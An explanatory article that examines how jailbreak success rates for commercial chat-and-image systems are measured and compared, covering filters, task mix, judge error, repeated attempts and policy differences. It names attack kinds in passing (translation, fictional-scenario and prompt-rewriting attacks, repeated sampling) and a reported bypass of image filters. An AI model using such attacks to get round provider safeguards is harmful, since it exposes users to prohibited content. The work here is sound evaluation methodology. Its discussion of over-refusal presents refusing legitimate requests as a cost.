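# Comparing jailbreak rates across commercial chat-and-image models: safety training or task mix?

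## Chat-and-image systems and how their jailbreak rates are counted

A chat-and-image system is a commercial product, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or xAI's Grok, that converses in text and also makes or edits images. The provider (the company that offers the system) forbids certain output, such as sexually explicit pictures, hate speech and help with self-harm. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets the system to produce such content anyway. Researchers count how often jailbreaks work and use the results to compare providers. If one provider's system produces prohibited content for 10% of harmful requests and another's for 30%, has the first provider done better at training its model to refuse?

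If one provider's system has a jailbreak rate of 10% and another's has a rate of 30%, the first may have better safety training, the part of a model's training that teaches it to decline harmful requests, but other factors also affect the rate. The first provider could have identical training and stricter filters around the model. Its image model might be bad at following instructions, so that harmful requests fail for the same reason ordinary ones do. Or the testers might have sent the first system mostly written questions and the second mostly photographs to edit, in which case the two rates come from different tasks. To tell these explanations apart, a reader needs to know what each product consists of and what the testers counted.

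### One request, from prompt to picture

When a user types a description into a chat window and asks for a picture, an input filter first screens the text and any uploaded images. The filter is a separate program from the chat model, and a request it blocks never reaches the model.

The chat model comes next. It is the language model that holds the conversation, and it can decline in words, answer in text, or pass the request to an image model. OpenAI's developer documentation describes image generation as a tool that the chat model calls when the user appears to want an image, rewriting the user's prompt in the process. Other providers have done the same, including xAI, whose 2025 documentation (in a copy hosted by Apidog) describes a chat model revising each prompt before the image model receives it. Microsoft told its cloud customers that they could not turn off rewriting for DALL·E 3,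 OpenAI's 2023 image model, and that a single prompt might lead to many variants. The image model therefore often works from words the tester did not write, and those words can change between two runs of the same test. A rewrite could remove the harmful part of a request without any refusal.

The image model then tries to make the picture. Google Cloud warns developers that its image model might refuse an unsafe prompt, separately from any block on the prompt or the response. Finally, an output filter checks the picture before the user sees it.

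Real products can have more checks than this outline shows. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety report from September 2026, describes a language model that first checks each request against policy. A second model, which OpenAI calls a monitor, then examines all the text and images going into the image tool, as well as the tool's output. OpenAI can therefore block a request at two points before an image is generated and at one point afterwards.

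Developers who use these systems through an API can see some of this from outside. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide says that the error for a blocked request may state whether the block came at the input or the output stage. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* explains that when a filter blocks a response, the developer receives an empty response with a code for the reason. OpenAI's guide also describes two ways to reach the same image model, either through a chat model or by sending the prompt to the image model directly. Developers can also set moderation to "low", which makes the filtering less restrictive. Two testers could therefore report jailbreak rates for the same image model after testing quite different chains of safeguards.

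A product's components can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes an image model added to ChatGPT as a component. The company's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation built into the chat model itself. In OpenAI's 2026 documentation, a chat model again calls a separately named image model. A single label in a results table can also cover more than one model. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested "Gemini-2.5" using Gemini 2.5 Flash Image for tasks that ended in a picture and Gemini 2.5 Pro for tasks that ended in text.

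A refusal can come from the model or from the system around it, which matters when judging safety training. Lee and colleagues counted the two separately. In a model-level refusal, the model declines in its own words; in a system-level refusal, the user gets an error message or no output. On text tasks, most of GPT-5's refusals came from the model, while most of Gemini-2.5's came from the system. On image tasks, the researchers saw only system-level refusals from both products, which they think may reflect extra filters on image generation. If so, a provider's refusal rate on image requests is weak evidence about how it trained its chat model.

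OpenAI has once published results that separate the effect of the chat model's refusals from that of the other safeguards. In March 2025, it ran a set of adversarial conversations against GPT-4o's image generation, first with only the prompt and output blocks and then with the chat model's refusals added (OpenAI, 2025). The score for avoiding prohibited output rose from 0.955 to 0.971, while the score for not refusing legitimate requests fell from 0.941 to 0.856. The chat model's refusals therefore removed about a third of the remaining violations but more than doubled the wrongful refusals. An outside tester would have seen only the combined figure, because outsiders cannot switch off the chat model's refusals. OpenAI ran this test on its own system, which it has since replaced.

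### Seven tasks under one name

A product with all these parts does several different jobs. Lee and colleagues sort them into seven tasks by what the user supplies and what comes back:

| Task | The user supplies | The system returns | An everyday use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to text | Text | Text | Asking for a recipe |
| Image to text | An image | Text | Getting a description of a photograph |
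| Text plus image to text | An image and a question | Text | Asking what a chart shows |
| Text to image | Text | A new image | Illustrating a story |
| Image editing | An image and an instruction | A changed image | Replacing a background |
| Combining images | Two or more images and an instruction | One new image | Putting people from separate photographs into one scene |
| Editing over several turns | A description, then further instructions | An image at each turn | Refining a poster step by step |

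The first three tasks have text outputs and the other four have image outputs. For the last task, Lee and colleagues used four turns and created the picture in the first.

Current products commonly let users both edit images and ask questions about them. xAI's *Model Capabilities* page shows developers how to merge several photographs into one picture and how to ask Grok questions about an image. Both features carry the Grok name, but testing one reveals little about the other. OpenAI reports its results separately. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a report on chat models, has individual headings for vision and jailbreaks, and its *Deployment safety* hub lists a separate system card for ChatGPT Images 2.6.

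*Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also uses seven tasks, but not the same seven. Four are questions about images, separated by whether the harm lies in the image, in the text, in both, or only in their combination. The other three are writing text, making an image from text, and editing an image. No task covers combining images or editing over several turns. An overall score across "seven tasks" can therefore cover different work in different studies.

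A system's task mix is the share of each task among the requests sent to it. Jailbreak success rates differ by task, and for the leading commercial products, image-output tasks have tended to be easier to exploit. If testers give two systems different mixes, the overall rates can differ even if the systems would behave identically on every task.

### Refusals, successes and safe answers

Testers start with a list of harmful goals, which are the prohibited results they want, as distinct from the wording used to get them. They send prompts and pass the responses to a judge, the person or model that decides whether each response counts as a success for the attacker. Judges make mistakes, which can distort a comparison. Testers calculate three rates from the results.

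The attack success rate is the share of harmful goals, or of attempts, that produce prohibited content according to the judge. The refusal rate is the share of requests the system declines, and outside testers normally include requests that a filter blocks. The safe rate is the share of responses the judge finds harmless, whether or not the system refused.

In a hypothetical test, a system receives 100 harmful requests, each sent once. It refuses 60 and gives harmless answers to another 15, such as general safety information or a picture without the prohibited element. Ten more fail because the system misunderstands the request, and the remaining 15 produce prohibited content. The refusal rate is then 60%, the attack success rate is 15%, and the safe rate is 60 + 15 + 10 = 85%.

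The attack success rate equals 100% minus the safe rate, provided both use the same requests and the judge classes every response as either safe or unsafe. A common mistake is to subtract the refusal rate instead, which counts harmless answers as successful attacks. Here that would give 40%, well over twice the true figure. Peng and colleagues' judge labels each response safe, unsafe or rejected, where "rejected" means an explicit refusal with nothing harmful after it. Their overall safety rate counts harmless answers and refusals together, provided the output is also harmless when judged without the request.

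The ten misunderstandings in the example count as safe, though no safeguard stopped them. Suppose the provider releases a model that follows instructions better, and all ten requests now produce what the tester asked for. The attack success rate rises from 15% to 25% while the refusal rate stays at 60%, even though the provider's safety training has not got worse.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their risk scores cannot separate sound safety training from a failure to follow instructions. Show-o, an open model, is a clear example. Its attack success rate on the image-to-text task was 0.0%, and its average severity score was 1.00, on a scale where a refusal scores 0 and a harmless answer scores 1. Since it gave no harmful answers, that average means it refused essentially nothing and produced harmless text instead. Show-o also scored 0.274 on MMMU, a test of questions about images, the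 lowest of the four model scores listed, so limited ability seems a likelier explanation for its 0.0% rate than safety training.

The opposite error is to credit a system for refusing too much. A system that declines every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Peng and colleagues therefore also ran their models on standard tests of ordinary ability, but they did not measure how often the models wrongly refuse harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

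OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT Images 2.5 show that block rates can differ widely between content areas even when attack success rates are similar. OpenAI sent prompts designed to produce prohibited images to GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, the more precise of the product's two versions. Of these prompts, 77.0% resulted in a safe image, 21.9% were blocked, and 1.09% produced a prohibited image that would have reached the user. For sexual content, 89.1% of prompts were blocked. For political content, 9.2% were blocked and 90.4% resulted in a safe image. The attack success rates were 0.52% and 0.35% respectively, so ranking the two areas by refusals would greatly overstate the difference in safety.

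A jailbreak rate also depends on whether it counts attempts, images or cases. *Safety Evaluation of Google's Gemini Nano Banana Image Model*, a small preprint of November 2025, covers eight cases in 24 attempts that produced 21 images. If six of those images had been explicit, the rate would be 25% of attempts or 29% of images, and if the six had come from four different cases, it would be 50% of cases. Published definitions can be unclear about the denominator. Lee and colleagues define the attack success rate as the fraction of generated outputs that are harmful. Taken literally, this excludes refusals, which would raise the rate in the 100-request example from 15% to 37.5% (15 out of 40). They probably include refusals, since they score a refusal as zero risk.

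### From finding flaws to ranking providers

Jailbreak testing began as a search for faults, which doesn't require measuring a success rate. Jailbreaks spread quickly on social media after ChatGPT's release, as Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024) recount in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models*. Meanwhile, providers hired people with the same skill. Before launching DALL·E 3 in 2023, OpenAI brought in outside experts for red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Even one successful attack is useful in red teaming because it shows the provider something to fix.

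Testers moved to scoring when they began keeping their prompts and running them again. For the GPT-4o figures above, OpenAI converted thousands of conversations from its human red teamers into an automated test. Once a set of prompts is fixed, researchers can run it on several companies' products and report the results side by side, as Peng and colleagues did with 16 models in 2026. The prompts don't have to resemble what users ask for, and some were included because they once worked against a particular system.

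Companies, regulators and journalists need different information from the resulting tables. A company buying a system for its staff needs the rate for the tasks they will perform. If they only ask questions about documents, a rate based mostly on image editing is of little use. Regulators are more likely to ask whether a product's safeguards are adequate at all, and Liu and colleagues include policymakers among their intended readers. Journalists report on companies by name. An October article, gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026), reported that security researchers had bypassed both companies' image filters with a method said to work with "relative consistency", but that isn't enough to rank the two companies.

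Providers also score their own models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* model card mentions evaluations and red teaming that helped improve the model and inform decisions. OpenAI compared both versions of Images 2.5 with the preceding Images 2.0, which had a prohibited-image rate of 1.64%, and found no statistically significant difference in that rate. It also cautioned that its test prompts do not reflect how often such requests arise in real use. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people make 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. Multiplying that figure by a rate from an adversarial test would not give the number of prohibited images that reach users.

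## Measurement theory: when two attack success rates can be compared

An attack success rate measures how often attacks succeeded on the requests that testers chose to send. People who compare providers usually want to know something broader, such as which product would better resist attackers in general. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) examine when the rates can support that broader conclusion, and argue that many published comparisons don't support the claims made from them. All six authors work for Microsoft, itself a provider.

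Their argument starts with a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard treatment. Nobody can dispute the gap among those patients, but doctors care about future patients, so they use the two percentages to estimate survival in a larger population. Calling the new treatment "better" is a further step, because it might have worse side effects or cost far more.

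Suppose the researchers had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Doctors would reject the comparison however many patients took part, because a larger trial would make the estimates more precise without correcting the mismatch in time periods.

Attack success rates work in the same way. Each one estimates a probability of success, and three things determine what that probability refers to:

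- The success criterion says which outputs count as prohibited.
- The distribution of harmful goals says which prohibited results attackers want and how often they want each one, including how many are text tasks and how many are image tasks.
- The conditions of attack say what the attacker can do, such as how many attempts they get and whether they can change the model's settings.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing two attack success rates. The probabilities that the rates estimate must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each rate must be a sound estimate of its own probability (measurement validity). Comparing two-year survival with three-year survival fails the first requirement, and a trial that recorded some living patients as dead would fail the second.

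Running the same test on every system doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If a developer has trained a model on the test questions, for example, the test no longer measures what it used to. A fair comparison also doesn't always need identical procedures. Measuring toxic speech in Canada requires one definition but separate procedures for English and French. Chat-and-image systems pose a similar problem because a judge that reads only text can't score a picture.

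### One attempt or hundreds

The paper's main example of an incoherent comparison comes from Huang and colleagues (2023), who tested two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. They reported a 31% success rate for an existing attack that adds optimised text to the prompt, and 89% for their own, which varies how the model samples its answers. They took one response per harmful goal for the existing attack. For their own, they generated eight responses per goal under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and had a scoring model pick the most promising. The 31% is therefore the chance that a single response succeeds, while the 89% is close to the chance that at least one of 392 does.

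A short formula shows how much this matters. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

Here 1 − *p* is the chance that one attempt fails, and raising it to the power *K* gives the chance that all *K* attempts fail. With *p* = 1%, the chance of at least one success is 1% for a single attempt, about 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 392, so a model that resists a request 99 times out of 100 will almost always count as broken after 392 attempts.

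Chouldechova and colleagues also tested the effect of repeating harmful prompts without any attack. They sent each of 160 prompts from an earlier study by Chu and colleagues to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, using a setting that makes its answers more random. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response was judged a success. Chu and colleagues had reported 31% for the same prompts sent once, 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods, and under 60% for most of the others. These figures are only roughly comparable because the two teams used different judges. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so the 83% doesn't show how current products would perform. Still, a study that allows an attack 50 attempts should also test each prompt 50 times without the attack.

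Repeating attempts can change which system looks safer. In a related experiment on Llama 2 13B Chat, making the sampling more random mostly left the average success rate of a single response at around 20%. But the share of goals with at least one success in 49 responses rose considerably, because more goals went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

Suppose system A has a 20% chance of producing prohibited content on each attempt at any harmful goal, while system B always produces it for 25 goals out of 100 and never for the rest. With one attempt per goal, A looks safer, at 20% against 25%. With ten attempts, A's rate rises to 89% and B's stays at 25%. Both rankings are correct because they describe users who make different numbers of attempts.

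Researchers often standardise the prompts and the judge but not the number of attempts. *Fair ASR* (2026) points out that many evaluations keep each attack's original search settings, which leaves the budgets unequal. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, report that results can vary widely between versions of the same attack, so they consider a single rate incomplete without that spread.

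It's also unclear how many attempts a real attacker would get against a commercial product. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges, excludes commercial models partly because harmful requests often got accounts suspended. A best-of-392 rate might therefore apply only to attackers who can keep opening new accounts.

### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

Even with the same goals and the same number of attempts, two rates can differ because the judge makes mistakes. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of prohibited outputs that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags. Let *a* be the true attack success rate, with one response per goal.

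A share *a* of the responses is then truly prohibited, and the judge flags TPR of them. The remaining 1 − *a* is acceptable, and the judge flags FPR of those. Adding the two gives the rate that testers should expect to report:

expected rate = TPR·*a* + FPR·(1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two equally safe systems, each with a true rate of 50%. The judge is right about 80% of the outputs from each, yet the expected measured rates are 46% and 60%. From these figures, the judge's TPR and FPR work out to 76% and 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. The judge's overall accuracy is the same for both systems, so reporting it would not have exposed the problem.

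The same thing could happen between text and images. As an illustration with invented error rates, suppose the true attack success rate is 20% on both kinds of task:

| Output | True rate | TPR | FPR | Expected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 20% | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.18 + 0.04 = 22% |
| Images | 20% | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.14 + 0.12 = 26% |

The judge alone creates a gap of four percentage points. If testers sent one provider's system mostly text tasks and another's mostly image tasks, part of that gap would look like a difference between the providers.

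Real judges do seem less dependable on images. Peng and colleagues' automated judge matched human labels 97.6% of the time on written text, 92.3% on new images and 93.0% on edited images. When they rescored the responses with a much larger judge, the share rated unsafe rose only from 21.7% to 22.2% for text, but from 36.0% to 42.3% for edited images. A six-point difference between two products' unsafe rates for edited images could therefore easily come from the choice of judge, though the rescoring doesn't show which judge was right.

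Combining judges may help. Lee and colleagues found that individual judges sometimes ranked the types of task differently from human raters, while an average of three judges matched the human ranking. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on individual responses and were still wrong. These results are compatible because errors on single responses can cancel out in an average.

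Testers who know a judge's error rates can correct for them by rearranging the formula, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

true rate = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the image row in the table, this gives (0.26 − 0.15) / (0.70 − 0.15) = 20%, the correct rate. The error rates have to come from a human-labelled sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that testers can reuse them for another model only if the judge makes the same errors on both. Correcting the 26% with the error rates for text would give 24.7%, which removes little of the bias. The correction also becomes unstable when a judge's TPR is close to its FPR.

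How much do a judge's errors differ between commercial models? Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, provide some of the few published figures. They labelled 600 responses by hand, all from jailbreak attempts seeking help with weapons or cyberattacks, and compared the labels with their automated judge:

| Model | Successful jailbreaks the judge missed | Failed attempts it flagged |
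|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 24.7% | 4.6% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 23.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | No successes to check | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | No successes to check | 0.0% |

Under the formula, a true rate of 20% would appear as 18.7% for Gemini and 17.8% for Grok, so judge error would explain very little of a large gap between those two models on this test. For the OpenAI and Anthropic models, the labellers found no successful jailbreaks among 100 responses each, so the judge's miss rate for those models is unknown. The judge's miss rate ranged from 11% for cyberattacks to 33% for biology, a larger difference than between Gemini and Grok. These figures don't cover image output.

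Other judges have done much worse. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compares four of them with 6,642 human labels on responses from open models. On plain harmful requests, one judge's accuracy ranged from 45% for Llama 3.1 8B to 58% for a larger Gemma model, where guessing would score 50%. However, the sample makes judges look worse than an ordinary test would, because it contains only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful. That leaves out most plain refusals, which are easy to score.

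Poor judging can also reverse a ranking of models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results from Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), who scored the same jailbreak with two judges. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT-based judge gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. Both models are old and from Anthropic, but a table that reported only one judge's results would not have shown that the order was in doubt.

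### Three judges score the same attacks

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, October 2026) tested how far such choices change a study's conclusions. The team ran eight attacks on three small open models, Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, using the same 50 harmful requests. Three judges scored the results. A keyword check counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. A trained classifier gave each response a risk score. A larger language model, Qwen3-30B, checked whether the response was a refusal and how specific and convincing it was.

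The ranking of the attacks depended heavily on the judge. A translation attack ranked first of the eight under the keyword check (96.0% success) and the classifier (62.7%), but last under the language model (2.7%). The researchers read the final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 of the 50 simply translated the request back into English, which was not a refusal but gave the attacker nothing useful.

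The number of attempts also affected the scores. On Vicuna, an attack based on a fictional scenario scored 32% with one response per goal, and a rewriting attack scored 64% with up to 25. When the researchers allowed each attack at most five responses, the fictional-scenario attack rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. They had also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the limit on responses may not explain the whole reversal.

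In a further experiment, they sent the 50 requests to Llama 2 unchanged, 100 times each, at a default setting. The success rate was 100% under the keyword check, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the language model. One author estimated it at about 42% from an informal reading. Much of the apparent success was therefore false, but even the lowest figure means the model eventually gave harmful answers to many requests it would normally refuse.

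False positives also build up over repeated attempts. The researchers calculate that a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses would report a success for about 39.5% of goals after 50 attempts each, even if every response was harmless. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that an attack that can sample up to 10,000 responses per request looked like the strongest of those compared, but came last after a correction for false positives.

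For someone comparing providers, the order of the models matters more than the order of the attacks, and that order held up better. These are the average success rates across the eight attacks, calculated from the study's results for each attack:

| Model | Keyword check | Classifier | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 87% | 28% | 47% |
| Qwen3 8B | 74% | 18% | 23% |
| Llama 2 7B | 45% | 15% | 10% |

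Vicuna was the most vulnerable and Llama 2 the least under all three judges, but the size of the gap depended on the judge. Vicuna's attack success rate was about twice Llama 2's under the keyword check and nearly five times as high under the language model judge.

The order of the models could also change with the judge within a single attack. In one attack, a second model refines the prompt over several rounds. The classifier rated Llama 2 the most vulnerable to it, at 60%, compared with 44% for Vicuna and 34% for Qwen3. The language-model judge rated Llama 2 the least vulnerable, at 8%, compared with 34% for Vicuna and 20% for Qwen3. A ranking of models based on one attack and one judge therefore deserves much less trust than one that holds across several of each.

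Nguyen and colleagues ran the full experiment only once, did not test for statistical significance and did not check the language-model judge against independent human labels. They also tested no commercial products. Their results show that these choices can reverse a ranking, but not how often they have done so in published comparisons of providers.

### Requests that not every provider prohibits

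A test can also go wrong in its choice of harmful goals. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts, ten in each of 16 categories, to break the usage policies of major providers. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that many were harmless, so a model that answers those hasn't failed. In the adult-content category, for instance, one prompt asks for tips on using adult dating apps and another asks how subscriptions to adult websites work.

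Chouldechova and colleagues also checked the ten prompts on political activities against the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. Answering would clearly have broken the policy for one prompt and clearly not for two, and the other seven were borderline. Several prompts ask only whether the model *can* produce campaign material, and a model that says yes and asks for details has not produced any. Chu and colleagues had reported that attacks in this category succeeded over 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's explicit prohibition, a conclusion that Chouldechova and colleagues call misleading.

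Comparing categories within one system has a related problem, because nobody has matched the difficulty of the prompts. The adult-content prompts might be much easier for a system to handle safely than the hate-speech prompts.

Providers' rules also differ. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) maps 11 risk categories to the content policies of three commercial platforms. All three prohibit hate, violence and sexual content, but political content gets the weakest coverage. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (January 2026) finds that Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google have specific terms on sexually explicit content, but xAI does not. The two papers cover different companies and documents, and providers revise their policies, so testers need to check the rules in force on the day of the test.

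Suppose 20 of 100 test prompts ask for campaign material, which provider A prohibits and provider B allows. Both providers prohibit what the other 80 prompts ask for, and each provider's system produces it for 8 of them, a rate of 10%. A's system also writes campaign material for 2 of the 20 prompts, and B's writes it for all 20. If campaign material counts as a successful attack, the overall rates are 10% for A and 28% for B, even though B's system followed its provider's rules on all 20 campaign prompts.

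Testers could score each system against its own provider's rules, but that favours providers with few rules. They could instead apply one standard to every system, which measures how easily people can get a given kind of content. Regulators may well prefer the common standard, but its results are poor evidence about safety training, because a provider that permits something has no reason to train its model to refuse it. The fairest comparison of safety training uses only goals that all the providers prohibit.

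### Finding a flaw without measuring a rate

Chouldechova and colleagues accept that red teaming can serve as an "existence proof," since one confirmed example shows that a system can produce a certain kind of prohibited content. Testers don't need a representative set of goals or a fixed number of attempts to find such an example, but they do need a clear success criterion and a careful judge to establish that the output is prohibited.

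A failed search for jailbreaks does not prove that a system is safe. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, 50 attempts would all fail about 36% of the time.

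## Controlled experiments: similar harmful requests set as text tasks and as image tasks

Testers usually write one set of prompts for text tasks and another for image tasks. If a system does worse on images, the cause could be the task or the prompts. A cleaner experiment sets the same harmful goal as several tasks, so that only the task changes. Lee and colleagues built their benchmark, UniSAFE, this way and published it in March 2026. They ran it on 15 models, including two commercial products, GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5 (a label that covers two Google models). Newer models have since replaced both.

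### One goal, several tasks

The team started with 20 short phrases for each subcategory of harm, each naming the smallest element that would make a request break the rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the phrases into descriptions of a prohibited picture or text, placed in an ordinary-looking context so that simple filters wouldn't block everything. It then turned each description into one request per task. Two expert reviewers checked every set of requests, and a third settled disagreements. The team dropped a whole set if any request in it was unlikely to lead to the intended result.

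That left 781 goals for pictures, each set as four tasks, and 1,226 goals for text, each set as three, for a total of 6,802 test cases. (An appendix lists 862 picture goals, which doesn't fit that total.) Three models acted as judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 nano and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model from Alibaba. The attack success rate is the average of their verdicts, with every category of harm weighted equally.

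| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Text to image | 26.4% | 44.0% |
| Image editing | 29.0% | 51.6% |
| Combining images | 34.8% | 43.5% |
| Editing over several turns | 31.3% | 53.9% |
| *Mean of the four image-output tasks* | *30.4%* | *48.3%* |
| Text to text | 6.2% | 36.4% |
| Image to text | 5.5% | 26.5% |
| Text plus image to text | 12.7% | 36.0% |
| *Mean of the three text-output tasks* | *8.1%* | *33.0%* |

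The means are simple averages of the published rates. The paper's appendix gives GPT-5's image mean as 32.97%, but that is exactly Gemini-2.5's text mean, so it looks like a copying error. Lee and colleagues also write that GPT-5 stayed below 5% on text tasks, although all three of its rates in their main results are higher.

GPT-5 had the lower jailbreak rate on all seven tasks, so task mix can't explain its lead over Gemini-2.5 in this experiment. But comparing GPT-5 on image tasks with Gemini-2.5 on text tasks could easily have hidden that lead, since those two mean rates are close.

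The comparisons within each group are the best controlled, because the goals are the same. GPT-5's rate rose from 26.4% when testers described the picture they wanted in words to 34.8% when they asked it to combine two pictures. With 781 goals, chance alone would move a rate of around 30% by about three points either way, so the rise is probably real. Gemini-2.5's rate rose when it had to edit over several turns, but not when it had to combine images. Lee and colleagues describe both newer tasks as markedly riskier for the commercial models, which is only partly true of Gemini-2.5.

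The way the test cases were built may have biased the results against Google. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image made most of the input pictures, and the team discarded a case whenever the model refused to make its picture. This removed some cases that Google's own safeguards would have recognised. The filtering is unlikely to explain the 30-point gap between the two products on text-to-text tasks, which need no input picture.

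### Different goals for text and for pictures

The comparison between text and images is looser, because no goal appears in both groups. A picture of a fight and a written threat both count as violence, but they are different harms, and one may be much easier to recognise than the other.

The categories differ too. Six, including violence and hate, appear in both groups. The image tasks add legal rights (copyright and the use of people's likenesses), and the text tasks add cybersecurity, privacy and scams. Since every category counts equally, a seventh of each image score and a third of each text score come from categories that the other group lacks.

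How much could that matter? Take the most extreme case, in which GPT-5 produced prohibited content for every legal-rights request and for none of the requests on cybersecurity, privacy or scams. Its mean over the six shared categories would then be

- images: (7 × 30.4 − 100) / 6 ≈ 19%
- text: (9 × 8.1) / 6 ≈ 12%

Images would still come out worse. The same assumptions give Gemini-2.5 about 40% for images and 49% for text, so the unmatched categories could in principle explain its whole gap. Nothing suggests the real figures are anywhere near this extreme, but the evidence that images are riskier is clearly stronger for GPT-5 than for Gemini-2.5.

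### Three judges and a human check

The size of the gap also depends on who is judging. These are the group means under each judge, calculated from the separate results that Lee and colleagues published:

| Judge | GPT-5, images | GPT-5, text | Gemini-2.5, images | Gemini-2.5, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32% | 3% | 48% | 22% |
| GPT-5 nano | 34% | 15% | 55% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 26% | 6% | 42% | 30% |

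All three judges ranked GPT-5 ahead of Gemini-2.5 and rated images riskier than text. But the gap between images and text for Gemini-2.5 is 26 points under one judge and 8 under another. Lee and colleagues conclude that any one of the judges could replace the group of three. That holds for ranking the two products, but not for measuring how much riskier images are.

To check the judges, three people rated up to 3,540 responses each on a severity scale from 0 (refusal) to 3 (high risk). Their average scores had a correlation of 0.962 with the judges' scores across 20 combinations of model and task. The correlation would stay high even if the judges were consistently too lenient on text, and they do seem to have been. On this sample, the judges gave Gemini-2.5 a mean severity of 1.58 for images and 1.27 for text. The human raters gave it 1.65 and 1.56, so most of the gap disappeared. A clear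 difference remained for GPT-5, which the human raters scored 1.10 for images and 0.76 for text.

Severity scores fall when a system refuses more, so they don't translate directly into attack success rates. Still, the human raters found a much smaller gap for Gemini-2.5, which is a reason for caution about the 15-point figure.

### Refusals by the model and by the system

GPT-5 refused more often than Gemini-2.5 on every task. Lee and colleagues counted a refusal as the model's own if any of 12 stock phrases appeared in the first 20 characters of the answer. They checked by hand that the phrases caught every case.

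Most of GPT-5's refusals on text tasks came from the model itself, so its 25-point lead over Gemini-2.5 on those tasks is reasonable evidence that OpenAI trained it to refuse more of these requests. Its 18-point lead on image tasks is weaker evidence of training, because all of those refusals came from the system rather than the model.

Readers can estimate how often GPT-5 refused from two published averages. A refusal scores 0 for severity, a harmless answer 1, and prohibited content 2 or 3. So start with one point per request, take it away for each refusal, add a point for each prohibited output, and add another for each output rated 3:

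mean severity = 1 − refusal rate + attack success rate + share rated 3

On text to text, GPT-5 had a mean severity of 0.47 and an attack success rate of 6.2%. The share rated 3 must be between zero and 6.2%, so the refusal rate was between 59% and 65%. On combining images, the image task where attacks succeeded most, the mean severity was 1.27, and the same calculation gives a refusal rate between 8% and 43%. GPT-5 therefore refused much less often on combining images than on text to text.

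### Uni-SafeBench and image editing

Peng and colleagues found a difference in the same direction, but their design was looser because the harmful goals differ from task to task. Their benchmark, Uni-SafeBench, has 2,939 harmful requests. They adapted the text requests from AdvBench, a public set of openly harmful prompts, took the text-to-image prompts from another public set, and wrote the image-editing requests themselves. A response counted as safe only if the judge rated it safe both with and without a summary of the user's intent.

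| Task | GPT-4o, safe rate | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, safe rate |
|---|---|---|
| Writing text | 98.1% | 99.0% |
| Questions, harm in both image and text | 88.8% | 87.9% |
| Questions, harm in the image | 96.1% | 92.1% |
| Questions, harm in the text | 95.4% | 97.4% |
| Questions, harm only in the combination | 92.7% | 90.8% |
| Text to image | Not tested | 66.9% |
| Image editing | Not tested | 52.4% |

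The team couldn't test GPT-4o's image output because OpenAI's interface for it was unavailable. They report overall safe rates of 94.6% for GPT-4o and 87.2% for Gemini. On the five tasks that both models performed, Gemini's rate works out to 94.0%, so nearly all of the apparent gap comes from two tasks that GPT-4o wasn't tested on.

Gemini produced unsafe results more often in image editing than in text-to-image generation, even though it refused more of the editing requests (35.8% against 22.3%). Of the requests it didn't refuse, roughly 74% led to an unsafe result in editing, against 43% in text-to-image. One plausible reason is that an edit only has to make one change to a finished picture, so there are fewer ways for the request to fail by accident.

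An output filter that checks only the finished picture would probably miss many harmful edits. The judge rated 45.4% of editing results unsafe when given the user's intent, but only 20.5% when given the result alone. Combining these figures with the overall safe rate shows that about 27% of editing requests gave a result that was unsafe only in light of the request, compared with about 6% for text to image. The exact share of harmful edits a filter would miss is uncertain because, without context, the judge matched human labels on only 79.9% of edited images, and the human annotators also agreed with each other less often on these images.

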